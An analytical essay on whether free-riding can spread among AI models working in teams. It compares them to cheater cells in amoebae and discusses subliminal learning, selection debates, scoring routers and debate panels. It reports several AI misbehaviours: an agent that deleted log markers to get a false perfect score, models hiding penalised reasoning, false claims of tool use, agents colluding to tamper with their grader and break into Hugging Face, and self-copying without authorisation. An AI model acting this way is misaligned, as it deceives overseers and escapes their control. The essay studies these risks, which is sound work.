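These defectors were told to defect, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents defect unprompted. Defecting effectively also took some planning. When the defectors used only an initial plan, which nobody checked or revised, the group kept 51% of its normal score on a combined measure of stability, compared with 16% under the full procedure. Overfishing also leaves fewer fish for the other agents, whereas Coder B's copying doesn't change Coder A's file. A component that used up the team's shared computing budget would be a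 closer match to overfishing.

Still, the damage happened within one game, before anything could have reproduced. It also happened in groups of identical models, so building a team from copies would not have prevented it. If the integrator runs the same flawed team for 300 customers, all 300 get the flaw, although free-riding has not become more common among the components.

### Can one model's habits pass to another?

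Models can pass traits to other models without reproducing. Developers often train one model on the output of another, a practice called distillation, and they use models to choose training data and judge answers. If Coder A's developer trained the next version of Coder A on text that Coder B wrote, that version might pick up some of Coder B's habits.

They might do so even when the text has nothing to do with the habit. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect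 in several OpenAI models and the open-weight model Qwen2.5.

The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student in which training could adjust only a small add-on to the weights, called a low-rank adapter. Adapters are a standard way to customise a model, so a common training method can make the effect much stronger. With enough data, Feng and colleagues also obtained the effect without an adapter, when all the weights could change.

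For a mixed ensemble, it matters whether the teacher and student must share a base model, the model a developer starts from before further training. Cloud and colleagues thought they must. They argued that if both models begin with the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved, and that the same numbers would have no such effect on a student with different starting weights.

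Several later experiments fit this explanation. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student taught by an ordinary teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives a student's answers, but they could not detect this when the judge had a different base from the student.

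Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more systematically and concluded that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. In each case they trained many students on numbers generated by a biased teacher, then counted how many preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student did.

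| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

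Even the 14% in the last row is above chance, but the effect is far weaker than between copies of one model. Tang and colleagues studied mostly animal preferences. They caution that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language. Feng and colleagues also found some transfer across base models, which they described as weak.

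One exception occurs when a developer trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, instead of training it on finished text. When Tang and colleagues did this, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the pairs, the different model was a more effective teacher than one with the student's own base. The signal may have been less hidden, since the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers excluded these names in a test with two Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger.

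Mixing base models makes it harder for hidden traits to pass between components. The cheater-cell analogy suggests the opposite, because mixing genotypes exposes a fruiting body to cheaters. An integrator can't assume that models from different companies have different bases, though, because two developers may have started from the same open-weight model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of OLMo, one that follows instructions directly and one that reasons at length first. The internal pattern for a trait in one variant also helped predict number sequences that the other produced under the influence of that trait. The same test on models from different families did not show this.

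Subliminal learning takes place during training, so working alongside Coder B doesn't change Coder A's weights. None of these experiments tested free-riding. The teachers' traits also didn't spread by giving the teachers an advantage. The researchers picked the cat-loving model as a teacher, and its love of cats did not bring it more students. Free-riding would spread the way cheating does among cells only if developers chose free riders as teachers more often because free-riding had earned those models credit.

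### Prompts, memories and messages

Models working in a team can influence one another through what they write. Kulshreshtha and colleagues cite earlier work in which one agent made something up and the others repeated it until the group treated it as an established memory. Habits could spread in a similar way. If Coder B wrote in the team's shared notes that renaming a few variables counts as finishing a task, Coder A might start doing it too. Replacing Coder B with another model would not solve the problem if the integrator kept the notes.

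This counts as inheritance under Lewontin's conditions, which allow for culture. It could also work faster than inheritance in amoebae. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, noted that evolvable AI systems could pass on acquired traits, which biological organisms generally cannot do. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes an agent called Continual Harness that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory as it works, and recommends that developers record where such prompts and memories came from.

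A habit may spread through notes for reasons unrelated to cheating. Other agents may adopt a bad shortcut because the note sounds authoritative, whether or not the shortcut benefited the note's author. Free-riding would have an advantage if, for example, the memory system kept only notes from agents credited with many completed tasks. Coder B's notes would then survive because of the work it had taken credit for. That design is plausible, but there is little evidence on how habits spread through shared notes, and the fabricated memories are a different phenomenon.

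### Models that copy themselves

So far, someone other than the model has decided how many copies to make. That would change if models could copy themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for the skills they would need to do so. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

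The tests cover separate skills in simplified settings. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses results from the third quarter of 2025 and finds improvement only under controlled conditions. According to Transformer, AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time. AISI also had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself spontaneously. Those judgements are now about a year old.

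More recently, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry debated the danger with the philosopher Maarten Boudry. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that when people use evolutionary methods to develop AI, they still set the goals and control reproduction at each stage. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, some without an explicit prompt and others without authorisation. They accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but warn that it could lead to evolution outside human control.

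Evolution requires more than the ability to make copies. Rana and Singh propose asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or other parts persist, whether these vary, whether anything selects among the variants, and what the system can reach in the outside world. A system that met all these conditions could evolve and could be very dangerous.

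An ensemble of models that copied themselves still might not contain any cheaters. If Coder B learned to start new copies of itself on the integrator's servers, it would become more common, but an honest coder with the same skill would multiply just as fast. The RNA strands in Lewontin's example also evolved with no group to exploit, because some copied faster than others. Selection among self-copying models would favour those good at copying themselves and avoiding deletion, whether or not they did their share of the work.

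Free-riding itself could spread only if it helped Coder B make copies. This could happen if every component had a fixed amount of computing time and could use any left over to run more copies of itself. Coder B would save time by taking Coder A's code and use that time to run more Coder Bs. An amoeba that avoids joining the stalk gains in much the same way.

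## Who selects among the models, and can deliberate selection favour cheaters?

People currently decide how many copies of most models run, either directly or through programs they write. Whether free-riding spreads therefore depends on the criteria those people and programs use. An integrator who duplicates the best-scoring components is selecting among them as a breeder would, and can likewise select for the wrong trait.

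Researchers have argued for several years about how much protection human control of copying gives, focusing mostly on whether AI systems will evolve to act against people. A model that benefits from the rest of the ensemble's work without contributing its share is a different danger, but it also depends on who selects the models and by what standard.

### The claim that selection will make AI selfish

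Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many of them, some succeed more than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who return favours. Hendrycks expected these circumstances to be missing for AI systems more capable than people, so the most selfish and ruthless systems would survive.

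*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, uses "selfish" broadly to describe any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI system that helps its developers build smarter but less understandable systems counts as selfish, even if the loss of understanding is only a side effect.

A cheating cell exploits other cells in its group. The models in an ensemble could all be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and still do their full share of the work, and a model could free-ride by doing less than its share without gaining any influence over people. Evidence for Hendrycks's claim is therefore not necessarily evidence that free-riding will spread.

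### How Darwinian is the development of AI?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think that selfishness follows. The conditions are a minimum, and processes that meet them can otherwise have little in common.

They describe the differences using the "Darwinian space" from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which works like a graph with many axes on which each evolving population has a position. One axis measures how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another measures how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than luck. A third measures how clearly some cells or members specialise in reproduction. Depending on their position, some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution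 and others are marginal, although both kinds meet Lewontin's conditions.

Boudry and Friederich list slime moulds, which include the social amoebae, among the marginal cases. Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells, or between one generation and the next. Yet cheating spreads among social amoebae when unrelated cells mix, so even a population far from the paradigm can be vulnerable to cheaters.

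AI development also differs from typical biological evolution in other ways. AI companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model can inherit traits from many earlier models, while most organisms inherit theirs from only one or two parents. Engineers also redesign whole systems at once, unlike mutations, which are mostly small.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. An aircraft engineer knows enough aerodynamics to predict roughly what a new wing will do, while natural selection works without such predictions. People can use foresight both when they create variants and when they choose among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because people who choose among random variants still determine what the population becomes. In their view, the more foresight directs the process, the less Darwinian it is.

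They therefore compare today's AI systems to domestic animals. The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats only partly meet it, since most roam freely and choose their own mates. Language models meet it easily, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Breeders have selected many dog breeds for meekness and obedience, and aggressive dogs often didn't get to reproduce. This breeding met Lewontin's conditions but produced the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes this kind of breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

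Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Competition between companies can also lead to results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

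The comparison with dogs is most reassuring about traits that breeders look for. Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals, without intending to change it. Foresight gives little protection against this, and an integrator who never thinks about free-riding could select for free-riding models in the same way.

### The 2026 exchange over breeders and ecosystems

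In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by warning of "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They contrast breeder selection, where people set the criteria and control copying, with ecosystem selection, where no one controls copying and whatever copies itself best in an open environment becomes more common.

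Breeder selection is already routine in computing. Since the 1960s, engineers have used genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a solution, keep the best and vary those again. Developers now use similar cycles to improve prompts and models. The standard for "best" is often a fitness function, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes as an automated criterion that reflects the researcher's goal.

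Tierra, a simulated world, is an example of ecosystem selection. Small programs in it copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no person decides which ones survive. Boudry notes that this kind of evolution has produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between them. Tierra's designer expected freely evolving programs to find ways of exploiting one another that people would never think of. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), which quotes him, adds that for this to happen, programs must be able not only to copy themselves but also to evolve new ways of interacting. Models in an ensemble can already say almost anything to one another, so if they ever copied themselves freely, they would probably meet the requirement for new interactions.

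Tierra's programs stay inside a sealed simulation, but Müller and colleagues think some AI research is drifting towards ecosystem selection. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI built with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes it as a system that improves by rewriting its own code. The machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at making further improvements.

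Boudry replies that this is still breeding. The machine scores its agents on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. People chose both tests, and an agent's results largely determine whether it has offspring. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

The two sides also disagree about whether domestic animals are a good precedent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry is a professor, explains that breeders have selected for traits that don't weaken their control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping from the farm. Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have improved for decades and which now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, while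 a model that is good at finding flaws in software might use that skill on the software that contains it.

Müller and colleagues also object that selection among models looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because different parties can act as breeders. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. The developer may have selected for obedience, but a platform that uses the model might select for keeping people online, and a criminal might select for getting past filters.

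Boudry argues that selection by many breeders is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers developed medieval crop varieties with no central programme. He adds that breeders who want different things are less likely to end up with the same kind of AI, just as dog breeders have produced very different dogs. If someone breeds a harmful model on purpose, the harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution.

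That answer works better for dominance than for free-riding, because people with different aims can still make the same mistake in measuring success. If thousands of integrators all credit a component for another component's work, free riders can do well in all their systems even though the integrators' aims differ.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that breeding under human control can also go wrong, partly because more useful systems tend to be harder to control and partly because tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that people will have to judge AI systems from the outside. But he says the same was true of almost all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about genes.

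They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. Both nevertheless want to prevent the release of self-copying agents into the wild.

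Boudry has the better case on who controls copying today, since Müller and colleagues themselves accept that the reported cases of self-copying did not come about through evolution. But Müller and colleagues are more convincing on whether human control is enough, at least on free-riding, because an integrator can control every copy and still favour the free rider.

### How a router can breed free riders

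Suppose the integrator gives up the fixed coding team and sets up a routed pool of five coding models. One is Coder B, which copies other models' work, and the other four do their jobs honestly. All five contribute to every project, and each starts with 20% of the work. After each round of projects, the router changes the shares:

new share = old share × (model's score ÷ average score)

The average gives more weight to models that did more of the work. A model that gets more work is run more often, so work in this pool has the role that spores have among amoebae. If the integrator switched the router off and kept the shares fixed, Coder B would keep 20% of the work regardless of its score.

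Now suppose the router gives every model on a project the same credit, 1.0, when the customer accepts the program, but deducts points for computing time to keep costs down. The four contributors lose 0.25 each, leaving them with 0.75, while Coder B uses hardly any computing time and keeps its 1.0. In the first round the average score is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.8, so Coder B's share rises to 0.2 × 1.0/0.8, or 25%. Each round multiplies the ratio of Coder B's work to the other models' combined work by 1.0/0.75, or four thirds. Coder B has about 51% of the work after 5 rounds and about 82% after 10.

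The router could instead score each model on its marginal contribution, which is how much worse the project would have been without it. Each contributor still gets 0.75, which is 1.0 minus the 0.25 deduction. If Coder B's copying and renaming is worth 0.5, perhaps because it tidies the code a little, Coder B's share falls to about 14% in the first round, 3% after 5 rounds and 0.4% after 10.

| Rule | Each contributor's score | Coder B's score | Coder B's share after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
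|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | No effect | No effect | 20% | 20% |
| Shared credit, no deduction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| Shared credit, deduction for computing time | 0.75 | 1.0 | 51% | 82% |
| Marginal contribution, same deduction | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.4% |

Coder B behaves the same way in every row, so the scoring rule decides the outcome. If the models share credit and the router ignores computing time, all five score the same and free-riding does not spread. Coder B gains only when the rule also penalises the extra computing that honest work requires. In the original coding team, the integrator paid for computing, so Coder B may have saved nothing by copying. Penalising slow or expensive answers is a sensible way to control a bill, but it gives models that copy an advantage.

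The table assumes that the scores stay the same. In practice, as Coder B gets more work, it will have less to copy, and customers will start to reject programs. Under shared credit, this increases Coder B's advantage. If poor work cuts everyone's credit to 0.5, each contributor scores 0.25 and Coder B scores 0.5, so the advantage grows from a factor of four thirds per round to a factor of two. As with the fbxA mutant in fully mixed populations, the loss doesn't hold the cheater back because everyone bears it equally.

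Marginal contribution avoids the problem but is hard to measure. The integrator would have to rerun each project five more times, leaving out a different model each time. The results could also be unfair, because if two honest coders can each write the same module, leaving out either one doesn't hurt the project, and neither gets credit. An alternative is to run many separate teams and duplicate the ones whose customers are most satisfied. If the work within each team stays fixed, Coder B can't gain from the credit it takes from its teammates, and it loses when its team does badly.

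This is breeder selection by Müller and colleagues' definition, because the integrator chose the criterion and controls the copying. It is also what Darwin called unconscious selection, because the integrator accidentally selects for free-riding while deliberately selecting for accepted programs and low bills. Rana and Singh call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say it will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. In this pool, a regulator can infer little about whether free riders will multiply from knowing that a person controls the copying.

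The router also creates a condition that Boudry considers absent from current AI. He argues that a language model's apparent deception isn't deception in the biological sense, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is mostly right for a chatbot answering one user, but in the pool, Coder B's future share of the work depends on the credit it gets.

One of Boudry and Friederich's arguments still counts against the spread of free riders. A harmful trait can build up by selection only if it becomes more common over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. An integrator who notices the problem can rewrite the score that afternoon, whereas nobody can tell a population of amoebae to change its rules. But the integrator may not have long, since a router that recalculates every hour would take Coder B from 20% to 82%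 overnight.

### More searching, wrong target

An integrator could respond to disappointing results by testing more candidate models or more versions of each. This doesn't help if the score is wrong, and two related preprints from 2026 help explain why.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices for all copies, and only the copies that made that choice reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, a lineage whose members always choose the task dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest over the long run has 80% of its copies choosing the task and 20% following the rule, even though its average copy makes the rewarded choice only 68%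 of the time.

By contrast, when a test environment rewards only tasks, each copy that follows the rule puts its lineage at a disadvantage, so selection favours copies that ignore conduct. If we treat doing one's share as the rule of conduct, selecting only for finished tasks would remove the components that stop to help others. Brennan and colleagues also find that agents can learn good conduct from an environment that rewards it, and that this learning is harder to undo the more such experience they have. But later training on tasks alone can still erode it, especially in agents with limited memory. Experiments with small neural networks gave similar results, but Brennan and colleagues say these do not establish that large language models work the same way.

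Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use the same framework to ask how quickly a population adjusts when its environment changes. If the environment rewards one action with probability p, and a lineage takes that action with probability f, the growth it loses in each generation is

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. It is zero when f equals p, and for small errors, doubling the distance between f and p roughly quadruples the regret.

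In the main simulation, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new environment. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to cut the population's regret to 1% of its starting value. If individuals can also learn and pass on what they learn, it takes 22. If they can generate a new variant of themselves in each generation and learn from there, it takes about 6, or about 4 with ten variants to choose from. The last method resembles an integrator or an AI agent that tries many versions and keeps the best.

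Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. Their Theorem 5 has three parts:

1. Measured against the evaluator's target, the agent improves just as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, and more variants make it improve faster still.
2. Measured against the real environment, the agent never reaches the best behaviour. It settles on the evaluator's target, and its true regret stays above zero.
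3. Natural selection can still correct the population as a whole, because individuals with the right behaviour leave more offspring, but the correction is slow when the evaluator is only slightly wrong.

For example, suppose the correct value is 0.6. If the evaluator aims for 0.8, the formula gives a regret of about 0.105, and according to the theorem the population's remaining regret eventually halves about every three generations. If the evaluator aims for 0.65, the mistake does less harm in each generation, with a regret of only about 0.005, but it lasts much longer because each halving takes about 64 generations.

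The correction in the third part assumes that some individuals already behave correctly and that reproduction depends on real success rather than the evaluator's opinion. These assumptions may not hold in an ensemble. In the routed pool, models are copied according to their scores. The four contributors behave well, but the router gives them less and less work, and nothing outside the score corrects this. The pool could therefore do worse than the population in the theorem.

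The individuals in Lo and Zhao's study don't work in teams or exploit one another, so none of them are free riders. But the study's result applies to any wrong target, including a score that credits Coder B for Coder A's work.

### What happens when real systems chase a score

The Darwin Gödel Machine had this kind of failure. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they haven't. As Lo and Zhao recount, the evaluation relied on markers in the agents' logs to catch these false claims. One descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. It got credit for solving a problem it had left unsolved, as Coder B might, although it had no teammate to exploit. The case supports both sides of the PNAS exchange, because people had set the test, as Boudry says, and breeding still went wrong, as Müller and colleagues warned it could.

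Learned scores have a similar weakness. Developers often train a model to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Lo and Zhao cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising harder for a reward model's score can widen the gap between that score and the real quality of the answers.

Training can also reward free-riding without any change in the number of copies. Suppose a developer trains the five coding models together and rewards all of them equally whenever the program works. Coder B gets the reward when Coder A does the job, so training does little to make Coder B start working. Researchers who train groups of agents call this the lazy agent problem. This shared reward resembles the shared-credit rule in the router example, except that it changes a model's weights and not its share of the work. Rewarding each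 model for its marginal contribution would help here too, but measuring that contribution is difficult for the same reasons.

Punishing bad behaviour has mixed results. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Boudry expects deceptive models to do badly because their developers retrain them, but penalising visible misbehaviour can favour models that are better at hiding it. If an integrator penalised Coder B whenever its log showed copying, Coder B could learn to leave the copying out of its log.

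The largest recent case occurred in the summer of 2026. According to Brennan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that the agents had directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. But the investigators also recorded agents helping others with no benefit to themselves, which is the reverse of free-riding. Brennan and colleagues caution that these observations don't show how the agents acquired their behaviour, so we can't tell from this case whether rewards for task performance produced it.

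Agents can also change their behaviour as soon as the rules change, without any selection among them. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations of language-model agents in a shared environment. When the agents had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9 to 14% of their actions, even at moderate pressure. In another version, every agent survived but only those that won over a mate could reproduce, and the attacks stopped completely. The researchers had not retrained the models or told them how to behave, so the agents were responding to the situation in their prompts with what they had learned in their original training. If Coder B can read how the router keeps score, it might begin to free-ride in the first round, before the router has moved any work.

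## Do differently trained models treat one another like unrelated cells?

The scoring rule determines whether free-riding is rewarded, whichever models are in the pool. But the cheater-cell analogy implies that the choice of models matters, because cheaters spread among amoebae mainly when unrelated cells mix. An integrator who followed the analogy would build the coding team from five copies of one model, assuming that similar training restrains models the way relatedness restrains cells.

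### Why similarity is not relatedness

Researchers can put a number on how alike two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare two models' answers to multiple-choice questions with this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would pick the same answer. Two models that each get 90% of the questions right would agree on about 81% of them if their mistakes were unconnected. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is about 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

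The formula for κ has the same form as the one for relatedness, r = (py − p)/(1 − p). Both take an observed overlap, subtract what chance would produce, and divide by the largest possible excess over chance. But r measures shared genes and κ measures shared answers, and only shared genes explain why a cell would give up its own reproduction for another. Coder A gets none of what Coder B earns, whether their κ is 0.5 or they are exact copies.

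Copies of a model also lack the history of selection that made amoebae self-sacrificing. Developers train language models to predict text and to give answers that people or automated graders score highly. Neither kind of training normally rewards a model for helping its copies.

Relatedness does become useful when an integrator duplicates successful components. Suppose an integrator runs 100 teams of five components, one in five components is a Coder B, and those with the most credit are duplicated. If every team has one Coder B, each team has the same mix as the whole population, so r is zero, and every Coder B gets credit for its teammates' work. If the integrator puts all the Coder Bs together in 20 teams, r is 1. Each Coder B then waits for another to save some work, so no program appears and none gets credit. Grouping like with like holds back free riders here much as it does among cells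 in soil, whether or not the copies favour one another.

A developer can give models a stake in one another's results by training them together and rewarding all of them when the team succeeds. This works with different models as well as with copies, although it can also teach a model to leave the work to others (the lazy agent problem). Developers can set what a model is like separately from whose success it is rewarded for, whereas an amoeba's genes determine both what the cell is like and whose reproduction counts as a gain.

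Similarity still affects how models behave together, even without a shared stake. Two copies with the same prompt will often make the same choice, which helps when they need matching date formats and hurts when each waits for the other to start. They may recognise each other's writing, and they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Labels split a group more than models do

If models treated their own kind as kin, a mixed group should divide according to which model each agent runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such divisions in groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents. The agents ran on open-weight models from three, four or five families, where a family is one developer's line of models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen or GLM).

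The groups played two games. In Leader Election, every agent votes in each round, and the group succeeds once at least three quarters of the agents back one candidate. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another until the group has shrunk to the size of its smallest family, and each removal requires about two thirds of the votes. In both games, an agent sends its vote and a short message to two others it chooses. The whole group succeeds or fails together, with no reward for having a leader from one's own family and no penalty for being removed.

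The researchers changed only what the agents knew about one another. Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true ones, and some saw shuffled names, so that every agent had a false one. After each game, the researchers traced which agents had gone along with whose votes and used an algorithm to sort the agents into communities. They scored how well these communities matched the families, from about 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one. They ran each set-up 50 times.

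| What the agents saw | What the communities are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No names | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled names | The false names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Agents split into factions because of their labels, not their underlying models. Without names, agents on different models mixed freely. With shuffled names, the groups split along the false names, even where this put copies of one model in different factions. The highest scores for true families under shuffling (0.18 and 0.29) come from groups of nine with families of four, three and two. In those groups, giving everyone a false name meant giving all the members of at least one family the same one.

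Family names might carry reputations, so Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the test with five colours in place of the names. The groups split by colour. In the 12-agent Exclusion games with shuffled colours, the communities scored 0.72 and 0.75 for agreement with the colours and about zero for agreement with the true families.

Each model gave slightly higher probability to text written by its own family than to text from other families, with or without labels. But this had little influence on whose votes an agent adopted. The preference for votes from an agent's own family was very small in the unlabelled groups, and in the labelled ones it followed the label. Amoebae recognise one another by surface proteins that their genes encode, whereas an AI agent's label is a line of text that an integrator can delete.

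Removing the name labels would save money. Averaged over the two games, groups that saw the true names used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The drop was generally larger in bigger groups. In a third task, each group elected a leader to answer a difficult science question on its behalf, and groups with labels were right about 10% less often than groups without. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents while keeping them available to whoever runs the system.

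These agents all had the same goal and none could gain by doing less, so the factions are a case of miscoordination rather than cheating. An agent that could gain from cheating might exploit agents with a different label more readily than agents with its own, but the experiment didn't test this. It also covered only open-weight models exchanging short text messages.

### Mixed teams against teams of copies

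Many integrators mix models because they expect better work. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early result with a system in which several models answer a question and further models use those answers to write better ones. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The score is how often a judge based on GPT-4 prefers an answer to GPT-4's own, corrected for length.

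In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit came from using different models or just from combining several answers. They used the same six models in a two-layer version of the system, where one model combines six answers. Alone, the best of the six models scored 53.1% and the weakest scored 25.4%. The system scored 59.1% when it combined one answer from each model, and 65.7% when it combined six answers from the best model.

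Li and colleagues found that combining several answers from the same language model worked better than using just one, because a model usually produces a different answer each time it runs. Adding other models increased the variety but brought in worse answers. In more than 200 further experiments, both variety and quality improved the result, but quality mattered more.

Li and colleagues tested mixing where it should help most, with three small models that specialized in general knowledge, code and mathematics. They tried 13 ways of mixing the models. On each subject, six answers from that subject's specialist beat all 13 mixtures. The margin over the best mixture was only 0.11 percentage points on general knowledge, but nearly four on code. The researchers then built a test that combined all three subjects, and two of the mixtures came out ahead on it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

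The comparison favours copies by assuming that the integrator already knows which model is best at each subject. The models are also old. Still, the fall from 65.7% to 59.1% is another loss that could be mistaken for free-riding but comes only from weaker models.

### What one bad peer costs

Copies of a model can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A different model might, if its answers influence the others, but its wrong answers may influence them too. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured both effects in debate panels of three agents that answer a question and then revise their answers over several rounds.

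In the main test, the panels worked on hard mathematics problems. One panel had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, and the other two each had two copies of it and one of gpt-oss-120b. In one of these mixed panels, gpt-oss-120b tried to answer correctly. In the other, it was prompted to argue confidently for a plausible wrong answer that the researchers had prepared.

| Panel | Honest agents' answers that changed after the first exchange | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Honest agents' final accuracy |
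|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llamas | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Two Llamas and an honest outsider | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Two Llamas and an adversarial outsider | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The three Llamas rarely changed an answer, and when they did, the new answer was nearly always wrong. With an honest outsider, changes were more than three times as common and usually for the better. An adversarial outsider prompted just as many changes, but nearly all of them were harmful. Panels of gpt-4.1 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Without an outsider, 74% of their changes were harmful, compared with 59% with an honest outsider and 76% with an adversarial one.

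Nilayam and colleagues also work out how much distrust an outsider can bear before mixing stops being worthwhile. If mixing with an honest model brings a bonus and mixing with an adversarial one brings a penalty, the break-even chance that the newcomer is adversarial is

bonus/(bonus + penalty)

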